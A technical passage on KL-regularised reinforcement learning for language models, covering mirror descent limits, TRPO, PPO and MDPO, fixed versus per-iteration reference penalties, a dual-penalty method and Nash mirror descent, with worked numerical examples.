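The starting policy π0 affects this limit in only two ways. First, its support determines which responses are possible. If π0 had given C a probability of exactly zero, no number of updates would have raised it, and the limit would be B. Second, π0 determines the split between responses that tie for the highest reward. If C were two different responses with the same reward, with probabilities 0.008 and 0.002 under π0, the limit would produce them 80 and 20 per cent of the time. How much more common A was than C at the start affects how many updates it takes to approach the limit, but not the limit itself.

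Ties are rare when a reward model gives fine-grained scores, but they are everywhere when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The limit is then the supervised model conditioned on being correct, with its variety among correct answers intact. This is a partial answer to Korbak's complaint that maximising reward alone allows a policy to collapse onto a single response. The objective does allow it, but exact mirror descent does not lead there when several responses tie. Among all optimal policies it finds the one closest to π0, because any policy π that produces only optimal responses satisfies

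KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π_∞) + log(1/p_0),

where π_∞ is the limit. The last term is the same for all such policies, so the divergence is smallest at π = π_∞. It also explains the numerator of the rate: log(1/p_0) is the KL divergence of the destination from the start. Huang and colleagues compare it with the squared distance from start to solution that appears in the standard bound for gradient descent.

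### Which policy comes first in the KL

TRPO and the KL version of PPO use KL(π_t‖π) where mirror descent uses KL(π‖π_t), which matters little for small updates. To see why, write the new policy as π(y) = π_t(y)(1 + d(y)), where d(y) is the relative change in the probability of y. Expanding the logarithm, both divergences come to

½ Σ π_t(y) d(y)²

plus terms of order d³, and they differ only in those smaller terms. In the running example, the first mirror descent step with η = 0.1 has divergences of 0.00121 with the new policy first and 0.00119 with the old policy first. With η = 1 they are 0.153 and 0.136.

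Larger steps can differ much more than these figures suggest, because the choice of penalty also changes which policy is best. Maximising E[r] − (1/η) KL(π_t‖π) gives

π(y) = π_t(y) / (η[λ − r(y)]),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no exponential in this formula, so repeated steps do not simply add up to one larger tilt. The first steps from π0 compare as follows.

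| Step size | Order in the KL | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | new policy first | 0.678 | 0.310 | 0.0118 |
| 0.1 | old policy first | 0.677 | 0.311 | 0.0120 |
| 1 | new policy first | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 |
| 1 | old policy first | 0.345 | 0.282 | 0.372 |

At η = 1, the old-first penalty allows the probability of C to rise to 37 per cent in a single update. The penalty weights each log-ratio by the old probability, which is only 0.01 for C, so it is small for promoting a rare response and large for abandoning a common one.

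Both KL orders nevertheless lead to the highest reward in the end. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) prove this in *Mirror Learning* for a much wider class of penalties. Apart from some continuity conditions, they require that the penalty is never negative and that both it and its gradient are zero at the current policy. Exact updates then never lower the expected return, and they converge to an optimal policy. Both KL orders meet these requirements, but a penalty toward a fixed π0 does not once the policy has moved away from π0, because its value and gradient at the current policy are no longer zero.

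### TRPO, penalised PPO and MDPO as approximations

The exact update assigns a new probability to every response separately, but training a large neural network changes shared weights using a limited batch of samples, so the update cannot be applied directly. TRPO, the KL version of PPO and Mirror Descent Policy Optimization (MDPO) approximate the update in different ways.

| | How it limits an update | Policy first in the KL | How it computes an update |
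|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Hard limit on the average KL | Old | One step along a corrected gradient, then a line search |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Penalty, with a fixed or adaptive coefficient | Old | Several passes over the data in small batches |
| MDPO | Penalty, with a step size that shrinks on a schedule | New | About ten gradient steps on the whole batch |

In the bound behind TRPO, Schulman and colleagues give the KL a coefficient of 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Their experiments used a γ of 0.99, which makes the coefficient nearly 40,000 times ε. They found smaller coefficients hard to choose reliably, and instead limited the average KL of each update to 0.01.

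TRPO uses a linear approximation of the objective and the quadratic approximation of the KL, both in terms of the network's weights. The matrix in the quadratic is the Fisher information matrix F, and the best direction under these approximations is F⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient. This direction is the natural gradient, for which the length of a step is measured by how much the policy changes rather than how much the weights change. The algorithm starts with the longest step that the quadratic approximation permits, then shortens it until the real KL is within the limit and the real objective has improved. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that without this line search, an occasional huge step ruined the policy.

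The natural gradient step is also close to the exact update. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that the natural policy gradient step and the KL mirror descent step are identical for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action. As η grows, the step approaches policy iteration, which switches straight to the action with the highest estimated value.

The KL version of PPO adjusts the penalty coefficient after each update, halving it if the measured KL was less than two-thirds of a target and doubling it if the KL was more than one and a half times the target. Schulman and colleagues argued in the PPO paper that no single coefficient suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. Their own results suggest that this difficulty is mild, since fixed coefficients of 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69 on the seven robotics tasks,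 against 0.68 to 0.74 for the adaptive versions. Changing the coefficient during training is also harmless in principle, because exact updates reach the same limit for any step size, whereas changing the coefficient of a penalty toward a fixed model changes which policy is optimal.

MDPO follows the theory most closely. It takes several gradient steps per update because the KL penalty has no effect on the first. At the start of an update π equals π_t, so the KL is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. The penalty takes effect from the second step, once the policy has moved. An implementation that takes a single gradient step and then resets its reference therefore has, in effect, no KL penalty. Tomar and colleagues tried different numbers of steps per update and found that ten worked best across their tasks and that one was clearly worse.

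MDPO had a higher average score than clipped PPO on all six simulated robotics tasks, and a higher one than TRPO on five. But with five runs per task, the confidence intervals of MDPO and TRPO overlap on four of those five, and TRPO was clearly better on the sixth task, a humanoid robot. The results are better evidence that a penalty can match TRPO's hard limit than that a penalty works better. Schulman and colleagues had found KL penalties inferior to clipping. Tomar and colleagues suspect that this result was mostly due to the small batches and the schedule for the coefficient, but they did not test these separately.

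Clipped PPO can get stuck on a mediocre action, a problem that the KL penalty avoids. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* describes a test with 100 actions, where half earn nothing, half earn about 0.5, and one earns 1. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. Until it samples the best action, it tends to raise the probability of the mediocre ones by the full amount that clipping allows, which makes the best action harder to find. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, 15 per cent of runs still got stuck. With a KL penalty that takes the new policy as its first argument, all 20 runs found the best action.

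### What goes wrong when a limit replaces the penalty

For any single update, a hard limit on the KL gives the same policy as a KL penalty with the right coefficient. But that coefficient changes with the data, and *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) shows that this matters when rewards are noisy.

One case studied is a choice between two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. In each phase the policy acts 20 times, estimates the difference from noisy rewards, and updates. With a penalty, the size of the update depends on the size of the estimate, so a slight apparent advantage causes a slight shift. If the policy starts from even odds, the log-odds of the better action after k phases are η times the sum of the k estimates, and over many phases the noise in that sum averages out. With a limit on the size of each update,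 the policy moves as far as the limit allows toward whichever action looks better, however weak the evidence. A single estimate with the wrong sign can then undo the progress of many earlier phases.

With noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate has the wrong sign in at least 13 per cent of phases if Δ is 0.5, and in at least 1.3 per cent if Δ is 1. These probabilities do not fall during training. Under a limit of 0.5 nats, the policy chooses the better action at most 61 per cent of the time in the phase after each such error. Lazić and colleagues prove that the total expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. With the penalised update, the loss grows no faster than T^(3/4), or √T if each estimate uses all the data so far. In their simulations, mirror descent converged for every setting, while the constrained update, which could be computed exactly here, kept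 returning to the worse action.

TRPO's own experiments seem to favour a KL limit over a penalty. In Schulman and colleagues' comparison, a natural gradient method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to make the simulated hopper and walker move forward, while TRPO succeeded with both. But the penalty method took a single step based on the quadratic approximation, with no line search, so it was a poor approximation of a full mirror descent update. The experiments also used a million simulation steps per update, which makes errors of sign much rarer. Lazić and colleagues attribute TRPO's success partly to accurate estimates. Their theorem concerns a limit that stays the same throughout training, so it does not show whether a gradually shrinking one would do better.

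Averaging over updates removes only errors that vary from one update to the next. If a reward model consistently overrates a response, as the proxy does with C, every update adds the same error to the exponent.

### When decisions span several steps

So far a whole response has counted as one action with a fixed reward. In a task with several decisions, the value of an action also depends on what the policy does afterwards. The update for action a in situation s therefore uses Q_t(s,a), the expected total reward from taking a and then following π_t:

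π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(ηQ_t(s,a)).

Q_t changes whenever the policy does. A good opening move may look poor at first because the policy does not yet follow it up well. The recursion now unrolls to π0 times the exponential of η(Q_0 + Q_1 + … + Q_{t−1}), so the policy after t steps is no longer the starting policy tilted by one fixed reward. The expected return is also no longer linear, or even concave, in the policy. Under mirror descent, it still approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/t for any constant step size, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the values are exact.

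That result does not settle whether the policy itself converges. If several policies are optimal, the expected return could converge while the policy kept drifting among them. Earlier work had ruled this out for the KL update. In *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, Li and Wei (2026) prove that the policy converges for a broad family of mirror maps, again with any constant step size and even with ties. With the negative entropy, the policy eventually approaches its limit at a rate close to exp(−ηΔt), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best actions. With squared distance, it reaches the limit in a finite number of steps, as it did in the running example. The theorem guarantees that the limit is optimal but does not determine which optimal policy it is. With the KL, two tied actions no longer keep exactly the probability ratio they had under π0, because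 their values can differ along the way even if they end up equal. The ratio in the limit can therefore depend on the starting policy, the step size and the intermediate policies.

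## When the two penalties give the same policy, and what using both does

Making k exact updates with coefficient β (a step size of η = 1/β) produces a tilt of k/β, the same as a single fixed-anchor problem with coefficient β/k. In the running example, four exact updates with a per-iteration coefficient of 1 therefore reach the target policy of a fixed anchor with β = 0.25. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this equivalence for a method that repeatedly samples responses from the model, weights them by exp(r/β) and fits the model to the weighted samples. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives it for reference resets, where the reference stays fixed for many gradient steps and is then replaced by the current policy.

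### One curve of policies

With a fixed reward and exact updates, both penalties lead to policies on the same curve,

π_s(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(s r(y)),

where s is the tilt. The curve starts at π0, where s = 0, and approaches the unregularised optimum as s grows. Along the way, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π_s, and the divergence from π0 rises at s times that rate.

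No policy with the same divergence from π0 earns a higher expected reward than π_s. If one did, it would score higher than π_s on the fixed-anchor objective with β = 1/s, which π_s maximises. The curve is therefore the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and divergence from the supervised model, whichever penalty a training run uses.

With a fixed anchor, an exact optimiser reaches a tilt of s = 1/β and stays there however long it runs. With a penalty toward the previous policy and the same coefficient, s grows by 1/β at every update for as long as the run continues. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the choice of reference as a setting of one algorithm, and this setting determines whether the target is KL-regularised or unregularised.

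Per-iteration updates can only reach tilts that are multiples of 1/β, so a larger β gives finer control over where to stop. As Shu and colleagues point out, the nearest multiple misses a desired tilt by at most 1/(2β), which changes log-probabilities by at most R/(2β), where R is the reward range. In the running example, this could change probabilities by a factor of e at β = 1, but only by about 10 per cent at β = 10.

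### Early stopping as an implicit anchor

As the step size shrinks, the updates approach a continuous flow. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) gives a short proof that the flow at time t is exactly the policy that maximises E[r] − (1/t) KL(π‖π0). For a single prompt, the flow raises the log-odds of one response over another at a constant rate equal to the gap between their rewards. By time t the log-odds have changed by t times the gap, which is the same change from π0 as at the optimum of the objective with a fixed KL penalty toward π0 and β = 1/t.

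A run that has only a per-iteration penalty and stops after t updates has an implicit fixed anchor with coefficient 1/(ηt). Four updates with η = 0.1 correspond to β = 2.5, a strong anchor in the running example. Doubling the number of updates halves the implicit coefficient, whereas with an explicit anchor it only brings the policy closer to the same target.

A single run with early stopping passes through all the smaller tilts, so developers can compare its checkpoints, whereas a fixed anchor needs a separate run for each value of β. But early stopping gives every prompt the same implicit coefficient only if every prompt gets the same number of updates. If the model could adjust its responses to each prompt separately, a prompt that appeared twice as often as another would have an implicit anchor half as strong.

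Müller and colleagues also recover the equivalence for tasks with several decisions, where it fails for the usual update because the action values change with the policy. Their KL compares how often two policies visit each situation and take each action there. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so the same proof works. The usual natural policy gradient instead compares action probabilities within each situation, and the equivalence is not guaranteed for it.

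### What breaks the equivalence

Suppose each round of training stops early, after covering only half of the remaining change in log-probabilities. With a fixed anchor, the target stays the same, so successive rounds reach 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of the intended tilt, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero. With a per-iteration penalty, the policy at the end of each round becomes the next reference, so each round adds only half of its intended tilt. After k rounds the tilt is k/(2β) instead of the k/β given by the formula, and later rounds don't make up the difference.

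A round can also miss its target in ways unrelated to the reward. If round i leaves an error e_i(y) in the log-probability of y, after k rounds log π_k(y) contains the sum of all k errors. Shu and colleagues call the gap between an actual and an exact update "drift", and their bound on the total reward shortfall adds up the drift from every round. Errors do not accumulate this way with a fixed anchor, because later training still aims at the original target. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, reference resets achieved a higher true reward than either a smaller β or a β that shrank on the matching schedule.

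A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the policies on the curve. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and adds θ to the log-probability of B and 3θ to that of C before renormalising. An exact tilt would add twice as much to C as to B, not three times as much. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.5, the best θ gives C a probability of 22 per cent, while two updates penalised toward the previous policy with coefficient 1 give it 26 per cent.

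They differ because the effect of θ resembles the effect of the reward more closely for some responses than for others. Early on, the policy mostly produces A and B, for which raising θ works just like raising the tilt, so the first update makes a large change and the second builds on it. The fixed-anchor solution depends only on how closely the effect of θ matches that of the reward at that solution, where C is already common. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) gives a general version of the condition for policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. Natural gradient training follows the exact flow if the features can fit the required change without error, and otherwise only approximates it.

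**A reward that changes between iterations.** If developers retrain the reward model during a run, per-iteration updates add up all the rewards used so far:

π_k(y) ∝ π0(y) exp([r_1(y) + … + r_k(y)]/β).

The target of a fixed anchor depends only on the latest reward. Suppose that, after four updates in the running example, new human judgements correct the reward of C from 2 to −1. With a per-iteration coefficient of 1, the next two updates lower C's probability from 64 per cent to 20 per cent and then to 3 per cent. A fixed anchor at β = 0.25 had the same target before the correction, but its new target gives C a probability of about 1 in 90,000.

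The per-iteration penalty's longer memory helps when changes in the estimates are noise. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with several decisions, in which the learner re-estimates action values at each iteration and makes a new error each time. With a per-iteration KL penalty, the policy depends on the average of all the estimates so far. The performance bound then depends on the size of the average error, so independent errors with mean zero cancel out. Without the penalty, the bound adds up the sizes of the individual errors, which cannot cancel. In a small test with such errors, the KL-regularised method converged and the unregularised one did not. The proof assumes that the learner solves each penalised update exactly, which neural networks do not do.

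**A reward that depends on the current policy.** Subtracting the policy's average reward is harmless, but if the rewards are also divided by their standard deviation, as is common, the number of updates no longer indicates an equivalent β. For the single prompt in the running example, the standard deviation is 0.48 under π0 but only 0.04 at a tilt of 10, where the policy almost always answers C. An update there would advance the tilt about 13 times as far as the first update did.

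Rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses. But if a response's score is its chance of beating the policy's own responses, the order can change as the policy changes. The updates then add up rewards that may conflict, and the formula for the fixed anchor's target policy depends on that policy itself.

### Both penalties in one objective

Let β be the total weight of the two penalties, with a share α on the divergence from π0 and the rest on the divergence from π_t. Each update then maximises

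E[r] − β [α KL(π‖π0) + (1−α) KL(π‖π_t)].

Written out, the expression in brackets is the average, over responses from π, of

log π(y) − α log π0(y) − (1−α) log π_t(y).

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from a single reference proportional to π0^α π_t^(1−α), which interpolates between the two policies on a logarithmic scale. The derivation of the reward-tilted target works for any reference, so the solution is

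π_{t+1} ∝ π0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(r/β).

If π_t has tilt s_t, the two powers of π0 combine into a single π0, and the new tilt is

s_{t+1} = (1−α) s_t + 1/β.

The tilt stops changing when s = 1/(αβ). Each update reduces the distance to this value by a factor of 1−α, so for any α above zero the policy converges to

π_∞ ∝ π0 exp(r/(αβ)).

This is the target of a fixed anchor with coefficient αβ. The running example with α = 0.5 and β = 1 approaches the β = 0.5 target:

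| Update | Tilt | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.318 | 0.591 | 0.091 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.259 | 0.618 | 0.123 | 0.86 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.95 |

If the penalty toward π0 has coefficient a and the penalty toward π_t has coefficient b, the tilt converges to 1/a. Each update covers a fraction a/(a+b) of the remaining distance, so a larger b slows training without changing the limit.

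This is hard to see when a total weight β is split between the two penalties, because lowering α both weakens the anchor and slows the approach to the limit. At β = 1, when α is 0.5, the limit has a tilt of 2 and the policy covers 90 per cent of the distance to it in four updates. When α is 0.1, the tilt is 10 and covering the same fraction takes 22 updates.

The factor 1−α also determines how long old errors last. Each later update multiplies both an error in the log-probabilities and the influence of an outdated reward by this factor. They never shrink if α = 0, and they disappear after one exact update if α = 1.

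Vieillard and colleagues find the same structure in tasks with several decisions. They add an entropy bonus with coefficient τ to a per-iteration KL penalty with coefficient λ. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from the uniform policy, so the bonus acts as a fixed anchor, with τ and λ in place of a and b. The policy then depends on a moving average of the value estimates, in which each update multiplies the weight of older estimates by λ/(λ+τ). Without errors, the values converge to the optimal values for the entropy bonus alone, and λ affects only the speed of convergence. With random errors, the moving average reduces the noise but never removes it. In preference games, where the reward depends on the current policy, the combined penalty also affects whether the policy converges.

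### Can the combined penalty reach beyond the anchor?

He and colleagues proposed this objective to fix what they see as a flaw in ordinary PPO. In their account, the penalty keeps the policy near π0 and clipping keeps it near π_t, so the policy must stay where the regions around π0 and π_t overlap. As π_t moves away from π0, the overlap shrinks and excludes policies with high reward. The interpolated reference moves towards better responses during training, so they expect it to let the policy reach regions that were inaccessible "due to limited reference support".

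If "support" means the set of responses with nonzero probability, the combined penalty cannot extend it. Every update multiplies by π0^α, so for any α above zero, a response with zero probability under π0 still has zero probability after the update. The proofs in the paper assume that π0 and π_t give every response a positive probability, so every response is already in the support.

The claim makes more sense for responses that are possible but very rare. The combined penalty can make these responses common, but a fixed anchor with coefficient αβ makes them just as common. The interpolated reference moves towards higher reward, but it also stops, at a tilt of (1−α)/(αβ), which is 1 in the example above.

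The overlap argument also fails for exact updates, because the region around π_t moves with the policy. The fixed-anchor objective is concave, so mixing a little of its optimum π* into π_t always raises the objective, and a small enough mixture stays within any limit on the size of an update. The policy can therefore keep improving until it reaches π*. Any advantage the combined penalty has over a fixed anchor of the same effective strength must come from inexact training.

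### How much of the measured gain could come from a weaker anchor

He and colleagues first compared three versions of PPO on a dataset of requests for help. Dual-PPO has the combined penalty without clipping, and Dual-PPO-Clip has both the combined penalty and clipping. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, using scores from 1 to 10 from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the training reward. The larger model also judged the results on 1,000 test prompts.

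| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 9.070 | 9.522 | 9.581 |
| Win rate over π0 | 80.87% | 88.40% | 90.37% |
| Win rate over PPO | – | 58.52% | 60.39% |
| Share α on π0 | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total weight β | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Effective anchor coefficient | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |

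The effective anchor was five times weaker in Dual-PPO than in PPO, and more than three times weaker in Dual-PPO-Clip. The judge also supplied the reward, so a weaker anchor should raise all these scores even if the responses become no better by any other standard. The smallest β the researchers tried for PPO was 0.01, slightly above the effective coefficient of either dual version.

Dual-PPO-Clip scored highest, although it differs least from ordinary PPO. Nine-tenths of its penalty weight is on π0, and the coefficient for π_t is only 0.001. It is close to clipped PPO with β = 0.01, a value that the search for PPO included. But its learning rate is three times as high and it makes one pass over each batch instead of four, which could account for much of its advantage.

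There is also reason to doubt that the anchor limited PPO's reward. Suppose π0 gives probability p to responses that score 10. A policy that produces only those responses, in their original proportions, earns 10 and has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from π0, so the expected reward at the fixed-anchor optimum is at least 10 − β log(1/p). If p is one in a million on every prompt and training used the raw scores, the optimum for PPO's β of 0.03 averages at least 9.59. PPO reached 9.07, and even the better dual version reached only 9.58. On those assumptions, PPO scored far below what its anchor allowed, so a weaker anchor is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

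He and colleagues also report that the dual versions earned more reward than PPO at a given KL divergence. If this is the divergence from π0, a weaker anchor can't explain the result, because under exact optimisation it only moves the policy along the curve of best trade-offs between reward and divergence. PPO must then have been below the curve, and the dual versions closer to it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the second penalty from the effects of the learning rate and the number of passes. Running ordinary PPO at β = 0.006 with Dual-PPO's other settings would test the second penalty's effect directly.

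The paper's main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces PPO with weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples responses from π_t, weights each by (π0/π_t)^α exp(A/β), where A is the response's advantage, and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. GPT-4-Turbo judged models trained for summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. DAR's average win rate over π0 was 92.4 per cent, against 85.2 per cent for GRPO, a variant of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. DAR led by 15 points on summarising but only 0.3 on harmless dialogue. With a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, the averages were 82.6 per cent for DAR and 75.2 per cent for GRPO.

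A weaker anchor is a less likely explanation here. DAR's effective coefficient was 0.005, while for GRPO the researchers tried values as low as 0.001 and chose 0.04. The scales are not strictly comparable, because DAR divides its advantages by their standard deviation. In another test, with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR's effective coefficient was 0.25, nominally much stronger than GRPO's 0.03. DAR still scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.54 against 8.43 out of 10, from a starting score of 8.33).

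Two further experiments suggest that the training method matters a great deal. When the researchers optimised DAR's objective by ordinary policy gradient, with the same coefficients, the reward collapsed during training. Reversing the order of the policies in Dual-PPO's per-iteration KL made training more stable but lowered the final reward. With exact updates, the order would not affect the limit.

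DAR's divergence plot is harder to interpret than its win rates because, for DAR, the horizontal axis shows the α-interpolated divergence, with α = 0.1. When an update barely changes the policy, this value is at most about a tenth of the policy's divergence from π0. DAR would therefore appear further left than a baseline with the same reward and the same divergence from π0.

Varying α gives the clearest match with the fixed-point formula. With β held at 0.05, lowering α made the responses better and longer, as expected from a weaker anchor if the judge favoured length. At α = 0 only the per-iteration penalty remains and the tilt has no limit. The model then wrote needlessly long responses, and 8 per cent of them lacked an end-of-response token.

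## Preferences that no single reward can express: Nash mirror descent

A reward puts all responses in one ranking. A group of people can have preferences that no ranking fits, even when each person is consistent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives an example with three annotators and three responses, called rock, paper and scissors here.

| Annotator | Worst | Middle | Best |
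|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | scissors |
| 2 | scissors | rock | paper |
| 3 | paper | scissors | rock |

Two of the three prefer paper to rock, two prefer scissors to paper, and two prefer rock to scissors. No reward can match these majorities, because it would have to be higher for paper than for rock, higher for scissors than for paper, and higher for rock than for scissors. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, a reward model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each response wins each of its comparisons with probability 1/2.

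### Win rates in place of rewards

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. Given a prompt and two responses, y and y′, the preference model estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Averaging this probability over responses y drawn from a policy π and y′ drawn from a policy π′ gives P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of π against π′.

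This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win more comparisons than the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Because the game is symmetric, it always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, π*. No other policy beats π* more than half the time, since otherwise a player would switch to it. When a single reward explains the comparisons, a policy that produces only the highest-reward responses has this property, so the equilibrium generalises the unregularised optimum.

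In the example, rock's win rate against a policy π is

P(rock ≻ π) = 1/2 + [π(scissors) − π(paper)]/6,

and the other two responses follow the same pattern. If π is uniform, the differences vanish and every response wins exactly half the time. Every other policy has a weakness. Always answering rock, for instance, loses to paper two-thirds of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In a similar cycle, suppose three groups make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population. The equilibrium produces the three responses 34, 34 and 32 per cent of the time, while a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the same response. If the first group became slightly larger than the others, that policy would switch entirely to a different response, but the equilibrium would barely change.

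The contrast is this sharp only because the example has no KL penalty. The fitted rewards of the best and worst responses differ by about 0.027, so with a fixed KL penalty toward π0 at β = 0.1, the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's would be only 1.3 times what it was under π0.

Koriyama and Liang question whether an equilibrium is the right goal, because it guards against the worst possible opponent and may be too pessimistic for a model that serves cooperative users. In their example, annotator 1 wants scissors and needs an average of three draws from the uniform policy to get it. If the model could see its last response and offer the one that most people prefer to that response, the average would fall to two.

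### Self-play with only the per-iteration penalty

Without a fixed reward, a learner can use the win rate against its own current policy. With only the per-iteration penalty, it maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), and the mirror descent step for a single reward becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

This is a form of self-play, since the opponent is a copy of the policy. Suppose the supervised model answers rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows the exact updates with η = 6, a large step that makes the pattern visible quickly.

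| Update | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(uniform‖π_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.76 |

Rock is common at first, so paper wins often and becomes the most common answer. Scissors then overtake paper, and rock overtakes scissors. By update 14 the policy favours rock again, more strongly than at the start. It is also easier to beat, since always answering paper now wins 63 per cent of comparisons against it, up from 54 per cent at the start.

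The last column never falls, whatever the step size. To see why, write p* for the uniform policy and p_t for π_t. The update changes log p_t(y) by ηP(y ≻ p_t) − log Z_t. Averaging over responses drawn from p* and reversing the sign gives

KL(p*‖p_{t+1}) − KL(p*‖p_t) = log Z_t − ηP(p* ≻ p_t) = log Z_t − η/2,

because the uniform policy wins half the time against any opponent. Z_t is the average of exp(ηP(y ≻ p_t)) over responses drawn from p_t. The exponential function is convex, so this average is at least the exponential of the average exponent, which is ηP(p_t ≻ p_t) = η/2. Hence log Z_t ≥ η/2, and the divergence cannot fall. It stays the same only if all three responses do equally well against p_t, which happens only when p_t is uniform. Near the uniform policy, each update multiplies the divergence by about 1 + η²/108, so a smaller step slows the outward spiral without reversing it.

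The average of all the policies so far does approach the equilibrium, provided that the step size is small enough for the length of the run. Adding up the changes in log π_t(y) over T updates, and using the fact that log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8, gives

P(y ≻ average policy) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π0(y))/(ηT) + η/8

for every response y. With η proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink as 1/√T. In the example, 10,000 updates with the best constant step size guarantee that no response beats the average policy more than 50.8 per cent of the time.

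Using the average policy means keeping every past model and choosing one at random for each response. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) reports no known use of this approach with language models. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself converges.

### Nash-MD: mixing in the supervised model

Munos and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by changing the game. Each player now pays for its own divergence from the supervised model, so the first player's payoff is

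P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π0) + β KL(π′‖π0).

Against a fixed opponent, the best policy is the reward-tilted target with P(y ≻ π′) as the reward. An equilibrium policy is the best reply to itself, so it satisfies

π*_β(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*_β)/β).

The formula does not give the policy directly, because the policy appears on both sides, but exactly one policy satisfies it. Another policy π can beat this one more than half the time, but its win rate is at most 1/2 + β KL(π‖π0). In the example at β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium produces rock 42 per cent of the time, paper 35 per cent and scissors 23 per cent, and a policy that always answers paper beats it 53 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01, no policy beats the equilibrium more than 50.3 per cent of the time.

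Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds the regularised equilibrium. An update starts by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy and the supervised model,

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π0(y)^(ηβ).

It then scores each response by its win rate against this mixture, and finally takes a mirror descent step from the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(ηP(y ≻ π_mix)).

The table shows one such update, starting from the paper-heavy policy that self-play reached at update 4. Here η = 3 and β = 0.1, so the supervised model has a weight of 0.3 in the mixture.

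| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 |
| Supervised model | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mixture | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.213 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 0.453 | 0.513 | 0.534 |
| Next policy | 0.252 | 0.513 | 0.235 |

Most of the improvement comes from the mixing, which lowers the probability of paper from 61 to 50 per cent. The mirror step raises the probability of scissors because scissors beats paper, but it also raises the probability of paper slightly.

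Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π*_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β‖π_t) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ηβ comes from the fixed anchor. Mixing multiplies every difference in log π_t by 1 − ηβ, so the influence of earlier policies gradually fades, as it does under the combined penalty with a single reward. The 2η² term allows for self-play pushing the policy away from the equilibrium. For small steps, the pull toward the equilibrium is proportional to η and the push away is proportional to η², so the pull is stronger until the policy is close to the equilibrium.

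The rock-paper-scissors game shows this balance exactly. If π0 is uniform, a Nash-MD update multiplies a small squared distance from the equilibrium by

(1 − ηβ)² (1 + η²/108).

With β = 0, only the second factor remains, and the policy spirals outward at any step size. With β = 0.1 and η = 3, the product is 0.53, so each update cuts the squared distance by nearly half.

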